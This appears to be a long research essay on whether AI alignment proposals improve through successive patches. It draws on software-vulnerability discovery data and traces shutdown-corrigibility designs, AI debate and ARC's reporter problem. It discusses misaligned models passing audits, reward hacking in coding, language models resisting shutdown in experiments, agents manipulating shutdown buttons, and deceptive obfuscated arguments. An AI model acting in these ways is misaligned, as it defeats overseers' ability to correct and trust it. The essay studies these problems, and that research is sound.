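Security specialists argued about this in 2006 on Bugtraq, a mailing list about software flaws. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Steven Christey (2006) wrote that a long history of bugs doesn't show that a product is less secure than others today. Christey would ask who had audited it, how extensively, and how complicated the latest flaws were. The flaws people were then finding in the mail program Sendmail were complex and hard to spot, as one would expect if people had already found the easy ones. Crispin Cowan (2006) replied under the same title that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, because a product's security changes only when something intervenes, such as a new maintainer.

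Cowan's rule works when the amount of searching stays the same, but that amount often changes. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analyzed a decade of software vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. In an extreme recent example, Mozilla fixed about 20 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The number rose because Mozilla had started searching with much better AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls the bugs "latent", meaning that they were already there.

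### Patches for dangers that may not exist

Some of the flaws on a proposal's list may be imaginary, which is the basis of Alex Turner's complaint about contorted designs.

In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Turner gives the example of a model that has learned by imitation and now gets a reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker objects that the model might learn to value the reward itself, and so try to manipulate whoever gives it. Turner conjectures that this won't happen if the model starts without a detailed picture of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen its existing concept of a diamond, and a motive to manipulate the reward might never develop. Turner admits that the conjecture could be wrong, but a designer who treats the objection as decisive will give up on simple rewards and build an extremely complicated scheme to remove any benefit from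 manipulation.

Demski replied that the game is a kind of search. A counterexample lowers people's estimate of one group of designs, but people can return to that group if the others look worse. They should also weigh how likely each counterexample is. If a builder's argument assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, the breaker can always answer that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in 1,000, which may be too high. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore.

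Demski also said that a builder may answer an objection by running an experiment, but admitted to a bias against this because tests on today's models may reveal little about far more capable ones. Turner then conceded that the criticism relied on imperfect memories and was aimed at the game as people usually play it, and agreed that the main point was that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty.

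After this exchange they agree about the rules but still disagree about how far an experiment's results will generalize. For a reader with a list of patches, it helps to separate those that address an observed failure from those that address an imagined one. If developers can remove a patch for an imagined failure from a current model and the failure never appears, the patch shouldn't count for much against the core, though it may still be worth keeping for a stronger model.

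### Whether flaws run out

Engineers have long used the rate at which people find faults to estimate how many remain. Their tools are called reliability growth models. One of the simplest, the Goel–Okumoto model, assumes that a program starts with N flaws and that people find them at a rate proportional to the number left. After time t,

rate of discovery = N × b × e^(−bt)

where b here sets how quickly people work through the remaining flaws. With 100 flaws and a b of 0.5 per year, they would find about 39 in the first year, 24 in the second and 14 in the third, and about 22 would remain. An engineer fits the curve to the discoveries so far and reads off N. If the rate isn't falling, the model gives no finite estimate, and fixing flaws has made no visible difference to how many there are.

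In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla feared that finding and fixing security holes was barely depleting the supply in much of the world's software. He found no clear downward trend in the rate at which flaws were discovered in four products, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. The data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate was constant, fixing a hole did almost nothing to reduce the number available to attackers.

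Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered with a more careful study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have always put security first. They traced each flaw back through the source code to find when it had appeared, because the database Rescorla used didn't record this reliably. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been in the code from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

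The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had earlier estimated from less data that the flaws would begin to run out sooner and faster. Only one of the seven growth models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably, and it implied that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws. That percentage is hard to interpret because the usual form of the model sets no upper limit on the total. They also couldn't measure how hard people had been looking, and a drop in interest would produce the same decline.

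In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. In both, known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from release to release as developers fixed inherited ones, but new code did not become steadily less vulnerable. Shi and colleagues warned that the latest releases might look better than they were because people hadn't yet found their flaws.

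Better searchers soon found many flaws that these curves had missed. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. One of them, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Many others were ten or twenty years old. The rate of reports did fall, but it reflected what people could find with the methods they had.

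Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, proposes tracking the age of newly reported flaws, a measure that is less likely to mislead. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he reasons that once tools can find nearly everything, only recent flaws will be left to find, so their age when reported should drop toward zero. In curl's records up to April 2026, neither this age nor the number of bug fixes had started to drop. Stenberg concluded, "We are not close", while stressing that this was only one project. He also noted that each fix can introduce a new bug, a possibility that simple growth models leave out.

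Later vulnerability counts from curl are mixed. According to the security company AISLE, a scan with Mythos in May 2026 produced one confirmed vulnerability. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a November scan in which another Anthropic service reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which should have lowered the number. But curl's code had changed since May and the scans may have used different models, so the two results don't establish a trend. The five minor flaws also don't show that the serious ones are gone, since the same service had recently found one that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time.

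The software record supports a modest version of the defenders' view. Fixing flaws reduces the number left in code that otherwise stays the same. But a slowdown in discovery is weak evidence that few remain, because the searchers may only have reached the limit of their methods.

Aviation, Decker's model for AI safety, is a better case for expecting flaws to run out. Barak cites a hundredfold fall in deaths per passenger-kilometer. This figure accounts for the amount of flying, and few people overlook a fatal crash, so it avoids two of the problems with software counts. But the record of an old design can be a poor guide to a new one. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. A new control feature had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because a faulty sensor gave it the wrong angle. Boeing had added the feature so that the MAX, which had larger engines,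 would handle like earlier 737s. Nobody could have learned of this danger from the earlier models' low accident rate, because those planes didn't have the feature.

### The chance of a new kind of flaw

A count of flaws also doesn't show whether the latest ones are of a familiar kind. heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* reports that Mozilla believed a top human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen from the model, and doubted that AI would discover entirely new forms. So a search can turn up hundreds of flaws but hardly any new kinds. The kinds matter more than the count for an alignment proposal, because one general fix may cover every flaw of the same kind.

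The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate how often new kinds will appear:

chance that the next flaw is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all flaws seen

Suppose reviewers have found 12 counterexamples to a proposal. The chance that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly the share of the 12 that are the only one of their kind, which is about 17 percent if there are 2 of these and about 67 percent if there are 8. This is because any of the 12 could have been found last, and it would then have been of a new kind only if none of the other 11 resembled it.

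With only 12 counterexamples, either estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The estimates also depend on how people sort the counterexamples. In the shutdown story, the system deletes a function, restarts itself and builds a helper. These are three different kinds if we sort by method, which makes the estimate 100 percent, but all one kind if we sort by motive, which makes it zero. A critic would prefer to sort by motive but wouldn't find the zero reassuring, because if the same kind of flaw keeps coming back after a patch, the patch didn't remove its cause.

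Patching can spoil the estimate as well. If every patch eliminates one kind of flaw, no kind can recur, so each later counterexample will be the only one of its kind even when very few flaws are left. Reviewers who read earlier reviews will also avoid repeating them. To get a useful figure, several reviewers would have to examine the same version of a proposal without seeing one another's results, and they would have to agree on the kinds of flaw beforehand. Demski's advice to keep a growing list of types of counterexample would help them agree.

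etn.se's *New problem* reports that software projects can now receive the same flaw several days running from different people. Those people may be using the same AI models, in which case the repeats mainly show that they are searching in the same way, rather than that few flaws remain. Estimating the number of hidden flaws from repeats also assumes that the next searcher will resemble the previous ones, so the estimate can't allow for a better one.

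How developers respond to a flaw affects how many similar flaws remain. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, objected to defining success as stopping yesterday's attacks. For years he had studied programmers' mistakes, including his own, and redesigned his tools so that the habits behind them could no longer cause trouble. By his account, people found four bugs and no security holes in qmail in ten years, at a time when more than a million mail servers ran it or a close relative. A short list of flaws is much better evidence for a program with so many users than for one nobody has examined. A patch that removes the source of a mistake can also eliminate flaws nobody has found, so two programs with the same number of known flaws can have very different numbers still hidden.

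### The first model to pass

Anthropic's Bumpers plan relies on the same kind of inference. When a retrained model passes its audits, developers have to decide what that result shows about flaws the audits may have missed.

Let q be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, then

chance that the first model to pass is misaligned = (1 − q)m / (q + (1 − q)m)

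If q is 0.5 and m is 0.05, the chance that a model that passes the tests is misaligned is about 5 percent. If q is only 0.05, it is about 49 percent. The tests catch 19 of every 20 misaligned models in both cases, but in the second, so few attempts produce an aligned model that misaligned models that pass are almost as common as aligned ones.

Nobody knows q in advance, and every failed attempt is a reason to lower the estimate. Suppose developers think at the start that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. If it were 0.5, more than half of all attempts would pass, so a run of failures suggests that it is 0.05. With m still at 0.05:

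| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance that it is misaligned |
|---|---|
| First | 12% |
| Third | 22% |
| Sixth | 41% |

These figures assume that developers learn nothing between attempts. A correct diagnosis should raise q for the next attempt, and the plan depends on this. In an early example from Anthropic, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, a flaw that was easy to see. After this diagnosis, changes to the training reduced the problem, but the released model still tended to take shortcuts. If later attempts fail in the same way after a supposed fix, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the table's figures are more accurate.

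Reusing the tests is a separate problem, because it raises m. Developers keep changing the training until the warning signs stop, which can happen because a change removed the misalignment or because it removed only the signs that these tests can detect. Anthropic acknowledges that each round applies a little selection pressure against the tests. It thinks that developers with excellent versions of all the tests it lists might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes. These are informal judgments, and Anthropic says that estimates depend on how likely one thought misalignment was to begin with.

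One remedy is to hold a test back. Anthropic recommends adding new tests late in the process if developers have made many attempts. Suppose a model has passed every earlier test and has a 49 percent chance of being misaligned. If it also passes a fresh, independent test that misses one misaligned model in five, the chance falls to about 16 percent. Passing would be much weaker evidence if developers had been training against that test since the first round. Anthropic would also doubt the whole set of tests if researchers found a model carefully reasoning about how to evade several of them.

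The decline that Anthropic expects once models far surpass people at reasoning would lower q and raise m. If q were 0.05 and m were 0.5, about 90 percent of the models that pass would be misaligned. Since 95 percent of all attempts would be misaligned, passing would hardly change anyone's estimate.

### Failures nobody sees

All of these estimates start from flaws that someone noticed. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that the most dangerous flaws are the ones people don't notice. Trial and error works well in most fields. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if it also works for AI alignment, so researchers who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

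It fails most simply when developers hide problems while trying to fix them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard keeps improving, but the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback does the same. People reward behavior that looks good to them, so training removes the faults they can see and favors any they consistently overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceitful. The penalty that Ward and colleagues tested likewise stopped only the cheating that its monitor could detect.

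Whether the flaws have run out or the remaining ones are hidden, people find fewer each month, reviewers mostly report familiar kinds, and models pass their tests. To tell which is true, a developer needs evidence about the search itself as well as its results.

People can also miss a flaw because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth's example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test wouldn't have exposed its effects on people, because they took decades to appear and only became obvious with large-scale use. Wentworth adds that consulting experts can't always solve this problem, since people who lack a skill often can't tell who has it. He also draws on Christiano's point that in alignment, trial and error can improve whatever people measure, such as their reported satisfaction, but can't show whether they are measuring what they want.

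One objection is that organizations hide problems all the time without destroying the world. Wentworth agrees, but says the world has survived this only because 20th-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. His answer explains why the stakes could be higher with AI, but it doesn't show that hidden failures will be common. His main argument is about where extra research would help most, and someone can accept it and still think trial and error will probably work.

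### A more capable system

A sudden jump in capability could make trial and error fail even if developers had found every flaw in their current system. Growth models assume that people keep testing the same thing. Suppose a proposal has 20 flaws, but today's AI model is capable enough to trigger only 10 of them. Testers find all 10, discovery stops, and the curve levels off as expected. The next AI model can trigger the other 10, but the earlier test record would have looked the same if the proposal had only 10 flaws.

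If capability rises gradually, as Shah and colleagues expect, developers might face only one or two new flaws at a time. If it rises in one large step, all ten could appear together in a system that is harder to correct. Better models can also help find flaws, as one did with a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. This would help developers most if they had a new model review the safeguards meant to contain it before relying on them.

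Better records would do much to settle the question. For each new generation of models, developers could publish how many hours reviewers spent, how many reviews found nothing, and how many flaws were of a new kind. Before testing began, defenders and critics could each predict how many new kinds of flaw would be found per 1,000 hours. Testers could also look for flaws that a separate team had planted. If they found 40 of 50 planted flaws along with 20 real ones, and the real ones were about as hard to find, there would be roughly 25 real ones in all.

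If new kinds of flaws became steadily rarer across several generations, including at least one large jump, while testers still found nearly all the planted flaws, it would be reasonable to think that few remained. If the rate returned to its old level with each generation, the patches would show only that developers had fixed the previous generation's flaws. A team can plant only the kinds of flaws it has thought of, so this test can't show whether testers would find other kinds. For a danger like that of leaded gasoline, developers would also have to release systems slowly and watch for effects that no one had predicted.

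## Three proposals followed fix by fix

Researchers have revised three alignment proposals for long enough that a reader can compare early versions with late ones. One is a design for a system that accepts shutdown, another has AI systems debate in front of a judge, and the third tries to get a model to report what it knows. For each revision, I ask which counterexample prompted it, how it changed the proposal's assumptions, and whether it also dealt with flaws nobody had in mind.

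### A system that accepts shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding against a dangerous AI system by keeping a finger on a detonator. The system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this idea in a mathematical model in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and should neither prevent nor cause the pressing. Any new systems it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. They rejected a list of penalties from the start, comparing it to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread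 by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

In the model, the agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest design gives it its normal utility if nobody presses and a reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. Soares and colleagues therefore added a payment that makes the two cases equal:

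compensation = expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown utility with one

Suppose normal operation is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 20. The agent then gets 80 in compensation for shutting down, so it expects 100 either way. It calculates the compensation separately for each action, so the two totals stay equal even if its prospects change. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. The proof covers ways of interfering that nobody has listed, which no set of penalties could do, but it assumes that the agent can estimate both utilities.

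They then reported two flaws in their own design. In one, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command takes a little extra work. If the agent skips that work, the harm occurs only after someone presses the button, and the compensation fully offsets it. So the agent skips the work, no matter how little effort it would take or how much harm it would prevent.

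The other failure involves a coin flip worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation raises the value of tails to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might commit to doing damage after any disappointing outcome so that people would shut it down.

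Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because that failure comes from the balancing itself. Utility indifference was still progress, because it tried to remove the motive for forbidden acts instead of listing them, and researchers learned from its failures what a better design would have to do.

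*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) kept the balancing and built it into a safety layer for any agent that maximizes utility. These agents have a reason to protect key parts of the layer, which addresses some of the original design's gaps. But the fix added a new condition, since the proofs cover only "non-hostile universes", where no outside force is strong enough to break the layer.

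Other researchers replaced the core. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), the agent tries to serve a person's goals without being sure what they are. If the person reaches for the switch, the agent has evidence that its plan is a mistake. But Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the design assumes developers already know how to make an agent care about a person's goals. It can also fail when the agent and the person have different information.

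Thornley proposed agents with no preference between futures of different lengths, which would have no reason to give anything up for a longer life. Cullen and colleagues trained small agents of this kind in 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to how much such agents give up. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collecting coins can press a button to get three more moves. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra moves would let it collect far more coins.

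Hudson's own repair targets every way of blocking a correction at once. An agent is heading for a target and must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button off the path disables these requests. If the developers ban refusal, the agent makes a detour to the button, and if they reward acceptance, it goes back to trigger more requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests for free, which makes the detour pointless. Each plan then gets the score it would have earned if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With some made-up values:

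| Plan | Original value | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The best plan is now to go directly and accept any request. Hudson proved that the method works for every goal that doesn't include its own preservation, without reducing performance. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its immediate score, and that the score correctly predicts the long-run value of each plan. Disabling the request channel must also lower the agent's score at least slightly, because the method gives the agent no reason to avoid interference that leaves its score unchanged. These conditions are demanding, but none requires a list of the ways an agent might interfere. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates, the case in which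 utility indifference failed.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, stopped trying to balance shutdown against the normal goal and ranked five objectives instead:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that would be hard to reverse.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted total, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proved that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, minimizes side effects, and only then does the task well. This replaces the core of utility indifference and adds assumptions, because the designers now have to measure four safety objectives correctly.

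The weights depend on the smallest side effect that counts. If task utility runs from −1 to 1, the fourth objective needs more than 20 times the task's weight when the smallest penalty for a side effect is 0.1, and more than 2,000 times when it is 0.001.

A second guarantee covers several rounds and allows for mistakes in learning the objectives and in planning. In simplified notation,

chance of a safety failure ≤ E × M × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

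E is the combined error, M grows as the safety margins between the weights shrink, T is the number of rounds, and γ is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. The bound rises in proportion to the error but exponentially with the number of rounds.

The theorem's other conditions make this worse. Each safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S limits the size of the agent's total score in one round. The smallest margin is less than the weight on side effects, which is less than two-ninths of S. So γ must be below 0.1, meaning the agent must value the next round at less than a tenth of the present one. After ten rounds, the sum in brackets is more than a billion. To guarantee a failure rate under 1 percent, the error would have to be smaller than about one 100-billionth of the margins. A separate bound, on gradual loss of control, still allows a 98.8 percent chance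 that a meter that tracks lost control passes its halfway point within ten rounds.

Nayebi also proved that no agent maximizing a single reward can be corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, and presents the ranking as the way around this result. But a weighted total is still a single number. The impossibility proof relies on an action that replaces all later rewards with a larger one. The off-switch game has no such action, which seems to be part of the reason the ranked agent escapes the result.

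Another objection is that an agent with strictly ranked goals may never get past the top one, since it can nearly always make slightly more progress on it. Nayebi answers that the safety objectives are checks on the current step, which the agent can satisfy completely. For example, waiting for approval earns the full score for the first objective. This works in the model, but it requires a person to approve every action, and the guarantee that people benefit depends on that person refusing whenever the action looks worse than shutting down.

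One reader noticed that nothing on the list forbids killing everyone, and asked whether the design needed a sixth objective. Nayebi replied that the fourth objective already covers this, because killing everyone would destroy many future options. This is the best sign so far that an add-on handles a flaw it wasn't written for, although whether the objective covers this case depends on which options the designers decide to measure.

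In February 2026 Nayebi published a revised version under the same title. It compares the agent's effects with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, whereas the 2025 version assumed the world would stay still. It also adds a measure of whether anyone has changed the agent's values. Nayebi narrowed the paper's claim as well. The first version announced an "implementable" framework and suggested how to measure each objective in a language model. In the revision, Nayebi claims a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game" and says it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. Lakatos would call this narrowing exception-barring, and it made the paper more accurate.

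Another paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), gives some support for giving shutdown priority. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

Hudson's method looks like progress to me because it removes the need to foresee each kind of interference. Nayebi's one-round theorem does too, but the guarantee for several rounds looks more like a rescue, since its conditions exclude almost any agent that plans ahead. The best defense of Nayebi is that the formula gives an upper limit, so real failure rates could be far lower, and that the safety checks themselves don't require the agent to look ahead.

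Thorstad would also dispute the favorable verdicts. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, but a request to stop is a reason to expect harm from continuing. If ordinary agents respond to such reasons, researchers have spent more than a decade repairing solutions to a problem that may be much easier than they thought. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time while solving math problems. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less in two of the three but only to 72 percent in the other. Other researchers found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the models they tested.

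None of these tests involved a task in which the model could do serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes testing more realistic by taking recordings of AI agents at work and inserting shutdown requests at different points. Fresh recordings also reduce the risk that models have seen the test in training. As of 2026, this line of work has several formal designs, each with its own conditions, and better ways to test whether current models need such designs.

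### AI safety by debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, who rewards whichever gives the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. An honest debater can rebut a long argument by pointing to one false step, and the judge then checks only that step.

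They supported this with a theorem that a judge who can check only short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only in an astronomical amount of time. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the final step and that the honest debater can do any calculation the argument requires. In a small experiment, a program that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

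Barnes and Christiano then tried debates between people and found that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity. A debater would use a word loosely, wait for the challenge, and claim to have meant something else. In 2020 they described a remedy, cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy can't tailor its answer because it doesn't know what has happened since. With this fix, debate relies on developers being able to save and rerun a copy of an AI system, which is a much safer assumption than that the judge will notice a shift in meaning. Cross-examination also enlarged the class of questions that debate could settle in theory, and one of the 2023 protocols uses it for another purpose, to reduce how much the judge has to read.

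Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a more serious counterexample called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides the claim into thousands of smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so they know that at least one of the smaller claims is false, but not which one. The judge could run the same test here, but many questions have no such test.

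The judge also can't reject every argument that the other side calls obfuscated, because a dishonest debater would say the same about any long but sound argument. Cross-examination doesn't help, since neither debater knows where the mistake is. This counterexample directly undermines the original bet, because a lie may be easy to construct and very hard to refute, even for a debater who knows it's a lie.

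In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater with a feasible amount of computation can beat an opponent with exponentially more. For computations without randomness, the number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the computation.

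The theorem requires that a feasible series of steps leads to the right answer and that a person could in principle judge each step, so the honest debater has the full solution and can defend any part of it. If human judgments vary at random, the theorem also requires that slight changes in the probabilities of those judgments don't change the final answer much. These requirements exclude questions whose answers the AI system knows by a route people couldn't follow step by step, and obfuscated arguments are most worrying for those questions.

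*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives the two sides different jobs. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, the estimator can give each step 99 percent without having to find the false one. A prover who doesn't know which step is false can't show that any of these numbers is wrong.

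But the same answer would defeat an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, giving each 99 percent leaves only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

as the probability of the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. It also assumes that human judgment is reliable on the smallest claims and that the two sides have comparable computing power. Under those assumptions, an honest debater can win without doing far more work than the opponent.

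Most debate experiments have tested easier cases than obfuscated arguments. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent for AI judges and from 60 to 88 percent for people. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clearest when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A debater who can quote the story can easily expose a lie, so these results provide little evidence about how well debate handles obfuscated arguments.

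Even a perfect protocol would be only part of a case for safety. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out four claims that such a case would need: training has made the system good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest after release, and its users can tolerate some errors. The case fails if any one of these claims is false, and the debate theorems mainly concern the second.

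Nayebi's 2026 version adds a proof that no protocol in a broad class, including the original debate game and both later versions, can certify for every possible system that it will never misbehave, however long it runs. This limit doesn't count against debate in particular, because it applies equally to the other oversight protocols in the class.

I count the debate revisions as progress because each theorem dropped or weakened an assumption that a known counterexample had exposed, and stated the new assumption precisely enough for critics to attack. Stability is the sort of condition Lakatos wanted mathematicians to add, because it comes from the step where the proof would otherwise fail.

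A critic could answer that the theorems became true by excluding the hard cases. Many important arguments about science or strategy may have many steps and depend on every one of them. If few of these arguments have stable versions, prover-estimator debate will work mostly on questions that people could have settled in some other way. The theorem does not establish how many real questions have stable arguments. Researchers could find out by collecting difficult questions with known answers and checking how much the conclusions change when they slightly lower the probability of each step.

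### Getting a model to report what it knows

In ARC's vault problem, ordinary training might produce either the honest reporter, called the translator, or the human simulator, which gives the answers a person watching the video would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu spent much of their 2021 report looking for a way to favor the translator.

One strategy was to give people AI assistants to help them understand harder scenes, and to train the reporter on their improved answers. But however good the assistants are, people will still not understand some scenes. A reporter that simulates a person with an AI assistant will fit the data just as well as the translator does, and will be wrong about those scenes.

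Another strategy was to penalize complicated reporters, on the assumption that translating is simpler than simulating a human mind. The breaker replied that the model might represent the world in terms very different from ours, so translating them could take a longer program than simulating a person. A penalty on computing time had a similar flaw. Converting the model's very detailed picture into human terms could take longer than imitating someone's rough guess, even though the model has already done the difficult computation.

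Both penalties kept the same core and added an assumption about which reporter would be penalized less. Neither handled the other's counterexample, and the human simulator still fit the data well under both. Christiano and colleagues treated the penalties as experiments on paper and published the counterexamples along with the strategies, although the penalties look like rescues when taken alone. ARC received 197 proposals in its early 2022 prize contest and awarded 32 prizes, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

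In late 2022 ARC changed the core of its approach. It now hoped to find an explanation for the model's behavior and check whether that explanation still applied, instead of training a reporter to answer questions. Suppose that on scenes people trust, the model predicts the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. If it makes the same prediction on a new scene because someone has put a picture in front of the camera, the old explanation no longer applies. Developers could flag the scene without knowing what had gone wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

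The explanations would be heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. A typical one assumes that two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This approach no longer needed an assumption about which reporter was simpler or faster, but it needed a precise account of when two predictions happen for the same reason.

An ARC researcher, who doesn't speak for the whole organization, wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher described the work as "mostly on the back burner", although some colleagues remain optimistic.

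ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. A disaster that happens once in a trillion uses would probably never appear in tests, so ARC wants to estimate its frequency from the model's internal workings. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of model, some method of this kind does at least as well on average as running the model on random inputs.

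ARC illustrates the difference by asking what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Someone who samples 100 of them and finds 60 that do will estimate 60 percent. ARC's alternative starts by assuming that the share is about half and that checking one number gives no information about the others. The sample then corrects the estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, so the overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50 percent. Because the method never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, it is useful against a model that might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

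ARC has an algorithm that outperforms sampling for a simple type of neural network with random inputs, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure, and the estimator needs advice about that structure. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of this problem. Unlike most research programs, it names a result that would count against it, saying that continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

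One counterexample to the new plan comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what the program does. If a model's weights could be scrambled like that, examining the finished model would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each structure as it forms. This adds the assumption that the structure is readable at that stage. But the same record might also supply the advice that the estimators need, though ARC says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

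The original problem remains, though it now concerns what to measure rather than reporters. The new plan needs a mathematical function that specifies which outcomes are good, to have something to estimate. For the vault, the function would have to distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing video of one. ARC describes the general version as distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good", and its researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

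The switch to estimation looks to me like progress in understanding models, but not yet progress on the vault problem. Unlike the 2021 strategies, the estimators give results that people can check, on networks that ARC can analyze. ARC's best reply about the vault is that it has put the problems in the correct order, because nobody can tell when a model is right for the wrong reasons without first understanding why it is right at all. Critics who think the same obstacle keeps returning would say that ARC has twice replaced the obstacle's core without removing it, and that better estimates for simple networks won't help with the part that has no definition.

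### The three records compared

| | Accepting shutdown | Debate | Reporting what a model knows |
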